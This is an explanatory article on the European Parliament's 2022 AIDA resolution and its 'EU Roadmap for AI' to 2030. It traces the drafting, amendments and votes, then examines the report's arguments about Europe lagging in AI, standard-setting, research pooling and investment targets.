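# The European Parliament's AIDA report and its EU Roadmap for AI to 2030

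## The committee, its report and the vote

On 3 May 2022 the European Parliament adopted a non-binding resolution on artificial intelligence in a digital age, with 495 members in favour, 34 against and 102 abstaining. Axel Voss, a German conservative, drafted the text for the temporary Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age (AIDA), which had worked on the subject for 18 months. In the resolution, Parliament argues that the EU has fallen behind the United States and China in AI and must act quickly to catch up. It sets out recommendations for the years to 2030 under the name "EU Roadmap for AI".

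### What an own-initiative report can do

Three institutions make EU law. The European Commission, the EU's executive, has the sole right to propose almost all legislation. The European Parliament, whose members (MEPs) are directly elected, and the Council, made up of ministers from the national governments, each amend the proposal and must then agree on a single text. The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, followed this process. The Commission proposed it on 21 April 2021, and it became law as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689.

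The AIDA report is an own-initiative report, meaning Parliament wrote it without a proposal from the Commission. One member, the rapporteur, drafts such a report and negotiates its wording with members from the other political groups. A committee votes on the result, and then the full Parliament votes on it by simple majority. If adopted, the report becomes a resolution, which states Parliament's political position but does not require the Commission, companies or governments to do anything.

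Parliament has a stronger tool, which is to formally ask the Commission for a law by a majority of all its members. The Commission must give its reasons if it refuses. MEPs had used this tool in October 2020 to ask for rules on AI ethics and on liability for harm that AI causes. They did not use it for the AIDA report, so the report could have only indirect influence. The Commission might take up an idea, or MEPs might reuse agreed wording when they negotiated a law. The journalist Luca Bertuzzi (2022), in *EU lawmakers adopt recommendations on Artificial Intelligence*, reported that several parliamentary officials warned against exaggerating even the link to the AI Act, where they expected much tougher negotiations.

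### The committee

On 11 June 2020, the leaders of the political groups agreed to create AIDA. Renew Europe, the liberal group, had unsuccessfully sought to have the committee cover digital business too, according to Agence Europe's *Group chairs reach agreement on special committees*. The full Parliament then approved the committee by 574 votes to 41, with 72 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Decision on setting up a special committee on artificial intelligence* tasked AIDA with analysing how AI would affect the EU economy in fields including skills, health, tourism, defence and energy. It also tasked the committee with studying the difficulties of deploying AI and the approaches of countries outside the EU.

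The last task, to draw up a roadmap, shaped the report more than the others. Parliament defined the roadmap as "a strategic plan" with common objectives for the medium and long term and the main steps towards them, according to Parltrack's record of the decision. The committee was to start from four Commission papers, including the 2020 White Paper on AI. It had 33 seats and a 12-month term, which Parliament extended by six months in March 2021.

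AIDA first met on 23 September 2020 and elected Dragoş Tudorache, a Romanian member of Renew, as its chair. Voss, the rapporteur, belonged to the European People's Party (EPP), the centre-right group and the largest in Parliament. Over the following year the committee held hearings, workshops and visits, and between February and June 2021 it produced six working papers on health, the Green Deal (the EU's climate and environment programme), external policy, competitiveness, democracy and the labour market. These papers formed the basis of the report's case studies. The committee could also draw on commissioned research. The European Parliament's *Report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2022), the version the committee sent to the full Parliament, includes in its opening list of references eleven studies from Parliament's internal policy department alone.

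Several AIDA members were also working on the AI Act. Tudorache and Brando Benifei, an Italian social democrat on AIDA, were Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, Tudorache for the civil liberties committee and Benifei for the internal market committee. Voss dealt with the proposal in the Legal Affairs Committee. Less than a week after AIDA finished, he was already predicting intense discussion of the proposal's definitions, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Axel Voss expects intense discussions in European Parliament*. Susana Solís Pérez, a Spanish liberal on AIDA, wrote an opinion on the proposal. This overlap gave these members a reason to care about the AIDA report's wording, even though the report was not binding. When the full Parliament voted on the report, the three institutions had not yet begun their talks on the AI Act, as Science|Business' *Parliament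 gives EU a push to move faster on artificial intelligence* (2022) noted.

### From the first draft to the committee vote

Two versions of the first draft exist. The official one, the European Parliament's *Draft report on artificial intelligence in a digital age* (2021), is dated 2 November 2021 and has 37 pages. Voss put a full version, dated 9 November and 55 pages long, on his website. He presented the draft to the committee that same day and told members that without action now, European values and companies risked being pushed to the margins.

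Members had until noon on 16 December to propose changes. They tabled 1,384 amendments, about 42 for every seat on the committee. The amendments fill five files, and the last, the Swedish edition of the European Parliament's *Ändringsförslag 1109* (2021), ends at number 1384. Voss himself tabled some, with EPP colleagues.

In paragraph 104, Voss had asked for a body to supervise AI law across the EU, and he preferred a board of national authorities and EU bodies to "a costly new EU Agency for AI". Members proposed several changes, recorded in the European Parliament's *Amendments 826* (2021). Social democrats including the Spaniard Ibán García Del Blanco wanted the agency instead. The Greens proposed keeping only the opening demand for a supervisor with adequate resources, which left its form open. The Left accepted the board but wanted to remove the High-Level Expert Group on AI, a panel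 of Commission advisers, from its membership. Andrus Ansip, who negotiated for Renew, "strongly" preferred the board and wanted business representatives on it. He also signed a second amendment, with Tudorache, that kept the board but removed the comparison with a costly agency.

All that remains of this in the European Parliament's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* (2022), Parliament's official summary of the adopted text, is a call for "consistent EU-wide coordination, implementation and enforcement" of AI legislation. The phrase is nearly identical to the opening of Ansip's version. The summary mentions neither a board nor an agency. The groups were close from the start on other points. For example, Voss and the German Green Damian Boeselager tabled almost the same paragraph in favour of regulatory sandboxes, supervised settings where a company can test a new system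 before selling it.

Negotiators handle this many amendments by writing compromise amendments, each of which replaces a cluster of competing ones. By 10 February 2022 they had finished only the first chapter and some points of the second, such as AI in medicine, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, last sticking points of Axel Voss’ report debated*. The passages on the Green Deal and on job security were still open, and the committee's mandate was due to end on 23 March.

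The progressive groups objected mainly to the draft's overall narrative, which they found too preoccupied with an international contest that Europe was inevitably losing, Bertuzzi reported. The revised draft dropped a warning that Europe could become a "digital colony" of China and Voss's call to reform the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, but kept the emphasis on the benefits of AI. Voss was also accused within Parliament of trying to link the report to the AI Act. The text still included his passages on risk-based regulation, sandboxes and police use of AI, but it left out facial recognition, the most contentious subject.

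AIDA voted on 22 March 2022, one day before its mandate ended. In the morning members adopted all the compromise amendments, and the amendments they covered lapsed. In the afternoon they approved the report by 25 votes to 2, with 6 abstentions. The European Parliament's *Procès-verbal de la réunion du mardi 22 mars 2022* (2022), the French minutes of the meeting, lists the voters by name. Nine members of the EPP, six of the Socialists and Democrats, five of Renew, three of the Greens and two who belonged to no group voted in favour. Both members of The Left voted against. The three members of the European Conservatives and Reformists (ECR) and the three of Identity and Democracy, a far-right nationalist group, abstained.

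### The vote in the full Parliament

The full Parliament voted along the same lines in Strasbourg six weeks later. HowTheyVote.eu's *Report on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*, which compiles official roll-call data, gives the following breakdown.

| Political group | For | Against | Abstained | Did not vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European People's Party (centre-right) | 155 | 0 | 0 | 22 |
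| Socialists and Democrats (centre-left) | 132 | 0 | 1 | 12 |
| Renew Europe (liberal) | 95 | 1 | 0 | 6 |
| Greens/European Free Alliance | 63 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| Identity and Democracy (far right) | 22 | 2 | 34 | 7 |
| European Conservatives and Reformists (national-conservative) | 3 | 0 | 51 | 10 |
| The Left | 0 | 26 | 8 | 5 |
| Members without a group | 25 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| Total | 495 | 34 | 102 | 74 |

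The first four groups supplied 445 of the 495 votes in favour, enough to pass the resolution on their own. Only Identity and Democracy was seriously divided. The split appears to have been between its two largest delegations, the Italians and the French. Across all groups, 29 of the 69 Italians who voted abstained, compared with 5 of the 68 French.

Press statements collected that day by IEU Monitoring (2022) suggest that supporters had different reasons for voting for the report. Voss wanted a legal framework with room for innovation, a single market with clear standards and "maximum investment". The Socialists and Democrats stressed protection. García Del Blanco called the report very balanced but demanded an end to AI surveillance at work, and Benifei promised to keep fighting biometric recognition in public spaces. Among the liberals, Ansip asked for much more investment, while Svenja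 Hahn, a German member, wanted the main points carried over into the AI Act. Tudorache, speaking ten weeks after Russia invaded Ukraine, presented rules for AI as part of a struggle between democracy and authoritarianism.

The large majority is therefore weak evidence that these groups agreed about AI law. They could vote together partly because the text left out facial recognition, which they would soon disagree about when debating the AI Act.

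It is harder to tell why some groups withheld their support. In the debate that morning, Pernando Barrena Arza spoke for The Left, Kosma Złotowski for the ECR and Alessandra Basso for Identity and Democracy. In committee, Barrena Arza had voted against the report and the other two had abstained. The European Parliament's *Minutes* (2022) lists the speakers but not their arguments, and the statements in IEU Monitoring's collection all come from supporters. The votes show that opposition came from both ends of the chamber, and that those on the right who withheld support mostly abstained.

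Parliament gave the adopted text the reference P9_TA(2022)0140 and published it in the EU's Official Journal on 6 December 2022 (C 465, page 65). MEPs had voted on amendments in plenary, so its wording or numbering may differ in places from the committee's April version. At least the first six paragraphs have the same numbers in both, according to the Polish edition, the European Parliament's *Sztuczna inteligencja w epoce cyfrowej* (2022).

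### What the report contains

After a short introduction, Parliament presents six case studies, weighing AI's benefits in each field against the risks and the obstacles to its use. On health, it expects better diagnosis and faster drug development, but wants a professional to oversee every decision. On the Green Deal, it estimates that AI could cut global greenhouse gas emissions by up to 4% by 2030, but puts the electricity use of data traffic and digital infrastructure at 7% of the world total and rising. On external policy and security, it warns of authoritarian governments that use AI to watch and rank their citizens, and of weapons that kill without human control. On competitiveness, it expects AI to raise productivity and growth where infrastructure and training are in place. On the labour market, it wants public debate to focus on how AI can complement human work. On democracy, it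 worries about dominant platforms that use AI to collect personal data and profile their users.

A comparison of the EU with the United States and China follows, and then the roadmap. Its recommendations come under seven headings:

1. A favourable regulatory environment, on how the EU should write and enforce its rules for AI.
2. The digital single market, on removing the barriers that still keep digital goods, services and data from moving freely between member states.
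3. Digital green infrastructure, on fast networks and computing power with a low climate cost.
4. An "ecosystem of excellence", on skills and research.
5. An "ecosystem of trust", on public understanding of AI, online public services and health care.
6. Industrial strategy, on investment and the needs of smaller companies.
7. Security, on policing, cybersecurity and military uses.

Anyone who checks this list against Parliament's official summary will find six headings there, because the summary leaves out industrial strategy.

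Parliament had asked AIDA for a strategic plan, and the roadmap recommends a single course of action with targets for 2030. It includes no alternative scenarios or probabilities. Its figures about the future are single estimates, such as the expectation that AI will add more than €11 trillion to the global economy by 2030. The only other future it describes is a warning from Parliament that the EU will have to follow rules set by others if it does not act "swiftly and courageously".

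The plan was therefore based on one view of the technology. In paragraph 15 of the committee's report, members describe current AI as able to solve only clearly defined tasks in narrow fields such as chess or image recognition. In the next paragraph they treat general AI as a hypothetical concept and record doubts that anyone can build it. If the committee had written a set of scenarios, it would have needed at least one in which AI became general much faster, and it would have had to ask which recommendations still held. OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, six days before the resolution appeared in the Official Journal.

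## The argument that Europe is falling behind and must set the rules

The political case for the roadmap stands at the start and end of the report, with a comparison of the EU, the United States and China in between to support it. Members never wrote it out as a formal argument, but it runs roughly like this:

- AI will bring great wealth, and with it power, to the countries that do well in it.
- The EU trails the US and China.
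- Whoever leads in the technology sets the standards for it.
- Standards carry the political values of those who set them.
- The EU must therefore become competitive in AI and be the first to regulate it.

Renew Europe (2022) made the same argument as Voss on the day of the committee vote, warning that if the EU did not set standards for AI, others would, possibly harming its economies, security and democracies. About two years later, Voss and his EPP colleague Eva Maydell wrote in the EPP Group's *Conclusions of the Special Committee on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age* that authoritarian states would make the rules if democracies did not.

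### The wealth at stake

The European Parliament expects AI to add €11 trillion to the global economy. In its official first draft, Voss gave the figure as €11 billion and described it as almost matching China's GDP in 2020. China's GDP that year was about €13 trillion, so he evidently meant trillion. Members corrected the unit and removed the comparison, but named no source. The figure may come from a 2018 paper by the consultancy McKinsey, which forecast $13 trillion by 2030, or about €11 trillion at 2021 exchange rates.

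A world total cannot show which countries will get the money. In paragraph 8, members expect the value to go to economies that "profitably develop, produce and adopt" AI, and countries that invent very little can still adopt it. The argument that Europe must lead depends more on members' claim that a few companies come to dominate digital markets. They argue that large platforms collect most of the data that AI systems learn from, so the platforms' dominance is likely to extend into AI. If they are right, the countries where those companies are based will keep much of the gain, but it will matter less who makes AI if it becomes a cheap input that anyone can buy.

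Voss's full draft also included an estimate that AI would raise labour productivity by 11 to 37% by 2035. The labour market chapter that the committee adopted omits the range and says only that AI could increase productivity. Voss and Maydell restored the range in their EPP text.

### How far behind is the EU?

Members compared the three economies on regulation, market position and investment. The table shows their main figures next to those in the European Parliament's full first draft, some of which the committee later changed or left out.

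| Measure | EU | US | China | Where it appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly equity investment in AI and blockchain (€25 billion worldwide) | 7%, about €1.75 billion | more than 80% together with China | more than 80% together with the US | Committee text |
| Venture capital and private equity, 2019 | €2.8 billion | €12.6 billion | €4.9 billion | Committee text |
| Venture capital and private equity, no year given | €1.2 billion | €12.3 billion | €4.8 billion | First draft |
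| Yearly public investment in AI | €1 billion | €5.1 billion | up to €6.8 billion | Both |
| Private investment in AI, 2018 | €3.4 billion | €31 billion | €21 billion | First draft |
| Share of new AI companies | 22% | 40% | 11% | First draft |
| Companies among the 100 leading AI firms | 4 | the vast majority | 3 | First draft |

The US leads the EU on nearly every measure here, but the gap with China is much less uniform. China invested more, but in the first draft the EU had twice China's share of new AI companies and one more firm than China among the top 100. The committee text drops both comparisons. It says only that the US leads in start-ups and that few of the leading companies are in the EU, so a reader cannot tell that China had even fewer.

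The investment figures also depend heavily on what they include. Equity investment is money paid for a share in a company, often a young one. It leaves out government spending and what companies like Google or Siemens spend on AI from their own revenue. The €25 billion total also covers blockchain, the shared-ledger technology behind cryptocurrencies. The figure for EU venture capital more than doubled between the two versions, while the American and Chinese figures barely moved, and neither version explains why.

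Paragraph 112, the clearest example of the problem, gives the EU's yearly public investment in AI, including national programmes, as €1 billion, using 2018 data. It then says the EU invested between €7.9 billion and €9 billion in 2019, 39% more than the year before, without explaining the difference. The larger estimate matches one by the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, which counts both company and government spending and includes items such as training and data. The €5.1 billion figure for the US covers only public money, so comparing it with the larger EU estimate would misleadingly put the EU well ahead. Science|Business, reporting on the plenary vote, gave another total of €14 billion in public and private investment, with a target of €20 billion by the end of the decade.

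The European Investment Bank, the EU's lending arm, estimated that investment in AI and blockchain fell short by €5 billion to €10 billion a year. Even the lower figure is nearly three times the equity investment that members attributed to the EU.

Members reported that Europe produced 26% of high-value publications on AI, but was home to only 7% of the businesses that patent AI and four of the 30 largest patent applicants. They took this as a sign that Europe does good science but fails to commercialise it. That is plausible, but the comparison is loose because the 26% is a share of papers and the 7% is a share of companies, regardless of how many patents each holds. European patent law also excludes computer programs "as such", and Voss had noted in his full draft that EU companies might find it easier to protect their AI inventions in the US.

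Later data support the diagnosis as far as the US is concerned. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* put private investment in AI in 2024 at $109 billion in the US and $9 billion in China. It counted 40 notable new models from American organisations, 15 from Chinese ones and 3 from European ones, which put the EU far behind both countries in producing models. But the US had nearly twelve times China's private investment and fewer than three times as many models, so private investment, which members had relied on for much of their comparison, is a poor guide to what a country can build.

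### The "digital colony" dispute

The groups disagreed less about these figures than about the conclusions Voss drew from them. In paragraph 6 of the official first draft, he called the global technology race "a fight for survival for the EU". He wrote that without swift action the EU would become "a digital colony of China, the US and other states". In several other places he called threats to Europe "existential".

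In the European Parliament's file of amendments to these opening pages, published in French in December 2021, the Socialists and the Greens each proposed deleting the whole paragraph. The Left proposed replacing it with a call to limit dependence on China, the US and others, and to make AI serve the general interest of EU citizens. Elsewhere, The Left proposed recalling Edward Snowden's revelations about spying by "so-called" like-minded partners, which suggested that the US was not obviously on Europe's side, but this addition was not adopted.

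The objection to Voss's tone also reflected a disagreement about why Europe trailed. He had written that the EU was failing to commercialise its inventions, which let foreign companies take its best ideas, talent and firms. Boeselager, with the Socialists Benifei and Miapetra Kumpula-Natri, replaced this with the argument that digital businesses grow at low cost and become more useful as more people join them, so a few platforms, mostly American, come to dominate. Their wording now makes up most of paragraph 5, almost unchanged. Voss's explanation favours more investment and fewer burdens on business, while theirs favours the use of competition law.

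The right also got part of what it wanted. Jörgen Warborn, a Swedish member of the EPP, wanted Parliament to state that rules, regulation and a lack of political commitment were holding Europe back. In paragraph 9, members instead regret that "a clear regulatory framework", political commitment and a forward-looking mindset are often lacking. Warborn's complaint about too much regulation became a request for clearer regulation, but his call for much more investment stayed in the text.

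In the final text, the warning about having to follow other countries' rules replaced the language about a colony and a fight for survival. Voss had concluded that the EU needed to become a global leader in AI to remain a global power, but the committee wrote that it needed to act as a global standard-setter. His original claim that to be a global power "means to be a leader in AI" remains in the report's explanatory statement, which a rapporteur writes on his own responsibility and members do not vote on.

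Voss used the image again in the plenary debate. He said that if Europe gave up its leading position, its countries would become "digital colonies subjugated to other regions that don't share our values", Science|Business reported. This time he named no country. Naming the US would have been awkward, since the final text proposes an alliance with it.

### Do leaders set the standards?

In the report, "standard" can mean a technical specification, an ethical principle or a law, and technological leadership does not help equally in setting each of them. A company whose product dominates a market can set a technical standard on its own, because other companies have to make their products work with it. Legislatures make laws, while formal standards come from organisations such as the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), where national bodies vote and influence depends largely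 on who submits proposals.

China's record fits this second route better than the first. In his full draft, Voss wrote that Chinese nationals had taken leadership positions in ISO and two other large standards organisations, the International Electrotechnical Commission and the International Telecommunication Union. China had gained these positions through organisation and persistence, even though, by Voss's account, it was still behind the US in AI.

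The premise that Europe is falling behind is also hard to reconcile with the conclusion that it must set the rules. *Artificial intelligence*, the European Parliament's press release on the first draft, said the EU needed to lead in AI in order to set global standards. Yet members also wrote that the EU was behind in the technology but ahead in regulation, and that it could use that lead to shape rules abroad. If only technological leaders set standards, a law from a bloc with eight of the top 200 digital companies should have little influence elsewhere, but if a large market is enough, the EU can influence the rules without catching up first. Members had good economic reasons to want a stronger AI industry, but they did not show that the EU needs one to set standards.

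The claim that standards carry values is easier to defend. A specification for facial recognition cameras might require them to record a person's ethnicity, for example, and every buyer would then get that function. Members were concerned that China had signed agreements on standards and cooperation with 52 countries through the Belt and Road Initiative, its programme of investment abroad. They wrote that several of these standards, including some on AI and surveillance, conflicted with human rights, but they named none, so the claim is hard to check. They also condemned European companies, which, despite good standards at home, had sold authoritarian governments biometric systems that would be illegal to use in the EU.

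### What became of the geopolitical proposals

The first draft was pessimistic about a worldwide agreement. Voss thought the stakes were too high for the most powerful nations to accept even minimum standards, so he thought democracies should work together instead. In the final text, members present the EU as "pushing for a global agreement", but cooperation among democracies remains the practical plan. Bertuzzi described this as the new focus after the colony passage was removed.

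MEPs wanted a technology alliance of democracies with shared values, in which countries would agree on common rules and pool resources where all would benefit. No single alliance emerged, but parts of the idea were carried out. The G7 countries agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, and in September 2024 the EU, the US and the UK signed the Council of Europe's convention on AI, the first binding treaty on the subject. Cooperation then weakened. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the US and the UK refused to sign the final declaration, which China signed.

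The EU and the US set up the Trade and Technology Council (TTC), a forum for ministers and commissioners, in 2021, and it first met in Pittsburgh that September. Members of the European Parliament saw it as a place to agree on global rules for AI and wanted to add a link between the Parliament and the US Congress. The TTC depended on the goodwill of both governments. Its sixth meeting, in Leuven in April 2024, was the last before Donald Trump returned to office, and the two sides negotiated their 2025 tariff deal outside it.

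Members proposed a transatlantic working group on AI, in which governments, standards organisations, companies and civil society would write common standards and ethical guidelines. The EU-US Trade and Technology Council (TTC) came fairly close to this. In December 2022 it published a joint roadmap on trustworthy AI, and expert groups then worked on shared terms, standards and risk monitoring. Their most concrete product was a list of agreed definitions, which is useful but falls far short of common rules.

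In response to China, the committee wanted the EU to prioritise developing its own standards and to help academics, civil society and small companies take part in international standards bodies. The Commission had already published a standardisation strategy with similar aims in February 2022. Europe's standards organisations later fell behind schedule on the technical standards for the AI Act. Meanwhile, China extended its ambitions beyond standards, proposing a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, with Shanghai as a possible headquarters.

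The committee went further than Voss on a treaty for autonomous weapons. He had asked for a treaty, alongside non-binding rules, on "lethal offensive" weapons without human oversight. He would have accepted a human "on the loop", who supervises the weapon and can step in, and he wanted NATO to help deter and sanction countries that stayed out. Members called instead for a binding ban on fully autonomous weapons, with a human "in the loop" who decides to select a target and attack. They also asked the Council to adopt a joint position. They dropped the sanctions and wanted NATO allies to support the multilateral talks.

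Those talks have moved slowly. In December 2024, 166 states voted for a UN General Assembly resolution on such weapons and three, including Russia, voted against, but it led to consultations, not treaty negotiations. The UN Secretary-General had asked for a treaty by 2026. The main expert group had until a review conference in November 2026 to settle the elements of an agreement, and its mandate did not commit states to making the result binding. The group works by consensus, so a single military power can block a deal.

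### Does regulating first bring influence?

Members called the EU "the first bloc in the world to introduce legislation on AI", and expected this to give it an advantage in setting international standards. The claim was generous, because the AI Act was still a proposal and members also mentioned China's new rules on recommender systems, the software that chooses what users see online. Those rules took effect on 1 March 2022, three weeks before the committee voted.

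The hope behind the claim, as Voss's full draft named it, was for another "Brussels effect" like that of the GDPR. Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, coined the term in 2012. She argued that companies often follow EU rules worldwide, without any treaty, because they cannot afford to give up the European market and find it cheaper to make one product than two. Her conditions for this effect, which do not include technological leadership, are a large market, regulators able to enforce strict rules, customers who cannot easily move elsewhere, and a product that is costly to split into regional versions.

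Voss used the term differently, writing that the EU's regulatory and market power would lead to "a competitive edge in AI". This claim about European companies does not follow from Bradford's theory. An American company that applies EU rules everywhere extends European influence without losing any business to a European rival. Members removed the name but kept the idea, and added, without offering evidence, that buyers would come to prefer trustworthy products.

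How far EU rules for AI spread abroad depends largely on whether a company can cheaply make a separate version of its product for Europe. Charlotte Siegmann and Markus Anderljung, in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (2022), thought companies could not do this for some systems. They expected large American companies in particular to build some high-risk systems to EU requirements from the start, and other governments to copy parts of the law. That same year, Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution predicted a more limited effect. He expected the Act to influence products sold worldwide and large online platforms, but a company that builds hiring software for one American employer has no reason to follow it.

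Some companies have since chosen instead to keep products out of Europe. In July 2024 Meta held back a model that could process images as well as text, citing the unpredictability of European regulation. Its complaint was more about data protection than the AI Act, but the decision showed that a company can treat Europe as a separate market.

Even if other countries copied the EU's rules, the values that members cared about might not spread. Marco Almada and Anca Radu, in *The Brussels Side-Effect* (2024), pointed out that the AI Act is built like a product safety law, which gives fundamental rights only limited protection. Countries that copy it could adopt the technical checks without the courts and rights that accompany them in Europe.

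On the definition of AI, the EU gained common ground with other countries by adopting an international text instead of exporting its own. Members recommended basing the legal definition on that of the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. Voss and Maydell later described this as a way to bring other countries' rules closer to Europe's. The final AI Act follows the OECD wording closely.

Governments are divided over the EU's approach. South Korea passed a similar general AI law in December 2024, with special duties for "high-impact" systems, and it took effect in January 2026. The US moved in the opposite direction under Trump. Within Europe, too, interest in being first to regulate has faded. Kai Zenner, Voss's head of office, writes in *Europäische Souveränität* that by May 2025 the EU had 133 legal initiatives for the digital sector, 101 of them already in force. He wants lawmakers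 to return to the EU's programme for simpler and better-tested rules. In March 2026 two parliamentary committees voted by 101 to 9 to postpone the AI Act's rules on high-risk systems, according to Agence Europe's *Report on revision of Artificial Intelligence Act largely adopted in European Parliament*.

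## Pooling research, money, skills and data

Much of the roadmap concerns how the EU's researchers, capital and data are spread over 27 countries, each with its own plans for AI and often its own reading of EU law. MEPs wanted to pool these resources but disagreed about what was preventing this, especially on data protection.

### Why members blamed fragmentation

Voss told Science|Business that market fragmentation was "the number one barrier". He argued that without common rules, investors and companies do not move money and data across borders, and innovation suffers. *The future of AI*, the European Parliament's summary for the public, likewise described existing EU and national laws as fragmented and slow.

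According to the European Parliament's committee text, a young company that tries to expand abroad meets contradictions between EU and national law and regulators who interpret the same rule differently. It also often lacks enough good data to train and test its system, partly because there are no common standards for combining data from different sources. If it grows anyway, a large technology company may buy it, or its founders may move to the US for capital. In the full first draft, Voss had written that American firms bought 130 AI companies in 2020, EU firms 30 and Chinese firms three. The committee left these figures out and added that some founders want to be bought from the start.

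Members also complained about the 27 national AI strategies, although governments had published only 20 of them by June 2021. This is weaker evidence because a strategy is a government's plan, and companies do not have to comply with it. Members called several of the strategies vague and accepted that varied national approaches help to show what works.

The full draft also contains a counterexample to Voss's argument. He wrote that the EU had no AI cluster to compare with Silicon Valley, Boston, Toronto, Tel Aviv or Seoul. Canada, Israel and South Korea have far smaller home markets than even the unfinished EU single market, so a strong cluster does not need a large unified market. The committee kept only Silicon Valley from this list, and presented Europe's scattered network of clusters more as a peculiarity of the EU than as a failure.

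### Research networks and computing power

The main proposal for research was the "AI lighthouse". Voss's full draft proposed one pioneering centre for the whole continent, with about €1 billion a year for ten years. The committee changed this to several lighthouses, which would build on regional centres of excellence, follow a common research plan and attract scientists from abroad. It also replaced the specific sum with a request for "sufficient" funding.

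A single centre can buy expensive equipment once and bring many good researchers together, but it may draw them away from poorer regions, and the other 26 governments have to accept that it will be in another country. A network is easier to agree on and lets researchers stay where they are, but it concentrates researchers and equipment less. Speaking to Science|Business, Voss described a network of centres as a way to "pool and combine European resources" and test products outside fragmented rules.

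Europe already had two such networks, both founded by researchers in 2018. The European Laboratory for Learning and Intelligent Systems (ELLIS) links leading machine-learning groups and trains doctoral students jointly. The Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe (CLAIRE) is broader, with hundreds of member laboratories from all branches of AI. MEPs proposed enlarging and aligning the two networks, together with two EU-funded projects, HumanE AI Network and AI4EU. Voss had wanted to go further, with a single AI mission that had clear milestones and regular evaluation.

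Several research networks with "lighthouse" in their names have since received money from Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. One of them, the European Lighthouse on Secure and Safe AI, began work in September 2022. The idea predates the AIDA report. The Commission had proposed a lighthouse centre in its White Paper of February 2020, and by the time of the plenary vote it was already working on a network of excellence centres, according to Science|Business.

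The Commission came closer to Voss's original plan in November 2025, when it launched a pilot called RAISE (Resource for AI Science in Europe). RAISE is meant to bring together computing power, data, researchers and funding for AI in science, but it is a virtual institute without a central campus. The pilot has €107 million, about a tenth of what Voss wanted to spend on his lighthouse each year.

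Members also asked for simpler applications for research funding, more consistent reviews and a predictable timetable, so that laboratories could plan several years ahead. They called for more university posts in AI with adequate salaries. They also wanted a larger budget than the €7.6 billion then allocated to Digital Europe, the EU's programme for putting digital technology to use.

The AIDA report observed that training AI models was becoming ever more expensive and that universities needed the means to do it, but it did not estimate how much computing power that would take. The EU could already provide computing power through EuroHPC, a partnership founded in 2018 through which the EU, national governments and companies buy supercomputers. In 2024 the EU changed EuroHPC's rules so that it could set up "AI factories", which combine a supercomputer suited to AI with data, training and technical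 help. By October 2025 EuroHPC had selected 19. Researchers can use them, but the Commission has promoted them mainly as a service for start-ups and smaller companies.

In February 2025 the Commission announced a much larger next step, a €20 billion fund for up to five AI gigafactories. By June, 76 groups from 16 countries had expressed interest in building one. Each gigafactory would have about 100,000 advanced AI chips, compared with about 24,000 in JUPITER, which opened in Germany that September as Europe's most powerful supercomputer. These projects pool European money, but JUPITER runs on chips from the American company Nvidia, and no European company makes an equivalent. More computing power therefore does little by itself for the "strategic autonomy" that members also wanted.

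### Money and a ten-year strategy

For industry, members proposed that the Commission first analyse the EU's strengths, weaknesses and riskiest dependencies on foreign suppliers, then write an AI strategy for the next ten years, with indicators of progress and yearly updates. The Commission would have to merge and simplify its many existing initiatives before adding them to the strategy. Voss had called these initiatives a "chaotic system" with contradictory timelines, definitions and targets.

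Voss's financial proposals were bolder than the committee's. In the full draft he asked for combined public and private investment of at least €20 billion to €25 billion a year, a dedicated AI investment fund run by leading investors, and a European stock exchange modelled on Nasdaq, so that fast-growing companies would not have to go to the US for money. None of these is in the committee's text, but members kept tax breaks for research, easier access to public contracts and share options for start-up employees. They also warned, as Voss had not, that large, undirected spending programmes could waste capital.

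The Commission has since published two plans that address many of the same issues. The AI Continent Action Plan of April 2025 covers computing, data, skills, the use of AI in industry and simpler rules. The Apply AI Strategy followed in October 2025, with about €1 billion to encourage the use of AI in sectors such as health, manufacturing and energy. Under this strategy, the Commission also wants to turn the European Digital Innovation Hubs, local centres that advise companies on technology, into "Experience Centres for AI". AIDA members had criticised the hubs' uneven abilities and the vague criteria for choosing them.

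The two plans overlap with the roadmap in subject, but the Commission's earlier plans covered the same subjects, so the overlap is not evidence that the Commission took the two plans from the roadmap. Neither plan is the ten-year industrial strategy with yearly indicators that members asked for. The closest match is the Digital Decade programme, under which the Commission reports every year on the EU's digital targets for 2030. The Commission proposed it in September 2021, before Voss presented his draft.

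### The 2030 targets

Few of the roadmap's recommendations contain a number. The table shows the main ones that do, with the members' starting figures and more recent data, mostly from Eurostat (the EU's statistics office) and the Commission's Digital Decade reports.

| Target | Starting point given by members | More recent figure |
|---|---|---|
| 20 million specialists in information and communication technology (ICT) | 7.8 million in 2019 | 10.3 million in 2024 |
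| 75% of companies using cloud services, big data and AI by 2030 | 7% used AI in 2020 | 20% used AI in 2025 |
| 5G in all urban areas by 2030 | 25% of people able to connect | 94% of the population covered in 2024 |
| Climate-neutral digital infrastructure by 2030 | None | No EU-wide figure |
| 3% of GDP spent on research and development | 2.32% in 2020 | About 2.2% in 2023 |

These were mostly existing EU goals. Negotiators dropped the new figures that Voss had proposed, such as €1 billion a year for the lighthouse and a goal of 80% of citizens using online public services within five years. Progress on the table's targets therefore shows how the EU is doing, but is a poor measure of the AIDA report's effect.

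According to the AIDA report, the EU had 7.8 million ICT specialists in 2019, and the number had been growing by 4.2% a year. At that rate, it would have about 12.3 million by 2030 (7.8 × 1.042¹¹). To meet the target of 20 million by then, the number would have to grow by about 8.9% a year, more than twice as fast. At the old rate, the EU would reach 20 million around 2042.

Growth sped up to an average of about 5.7% a year between 2019 and 2024, although part of the increase may come from changes in the statistics. That was still too slow, and the EU now needs about 11.7% a year to meet the target. Women held fewer than one in five of these jobs in 2024, compared with one in six in the members' figures. The target is also now a less certain measure of what Europe needs, because the Commission set it before AI could write much software.

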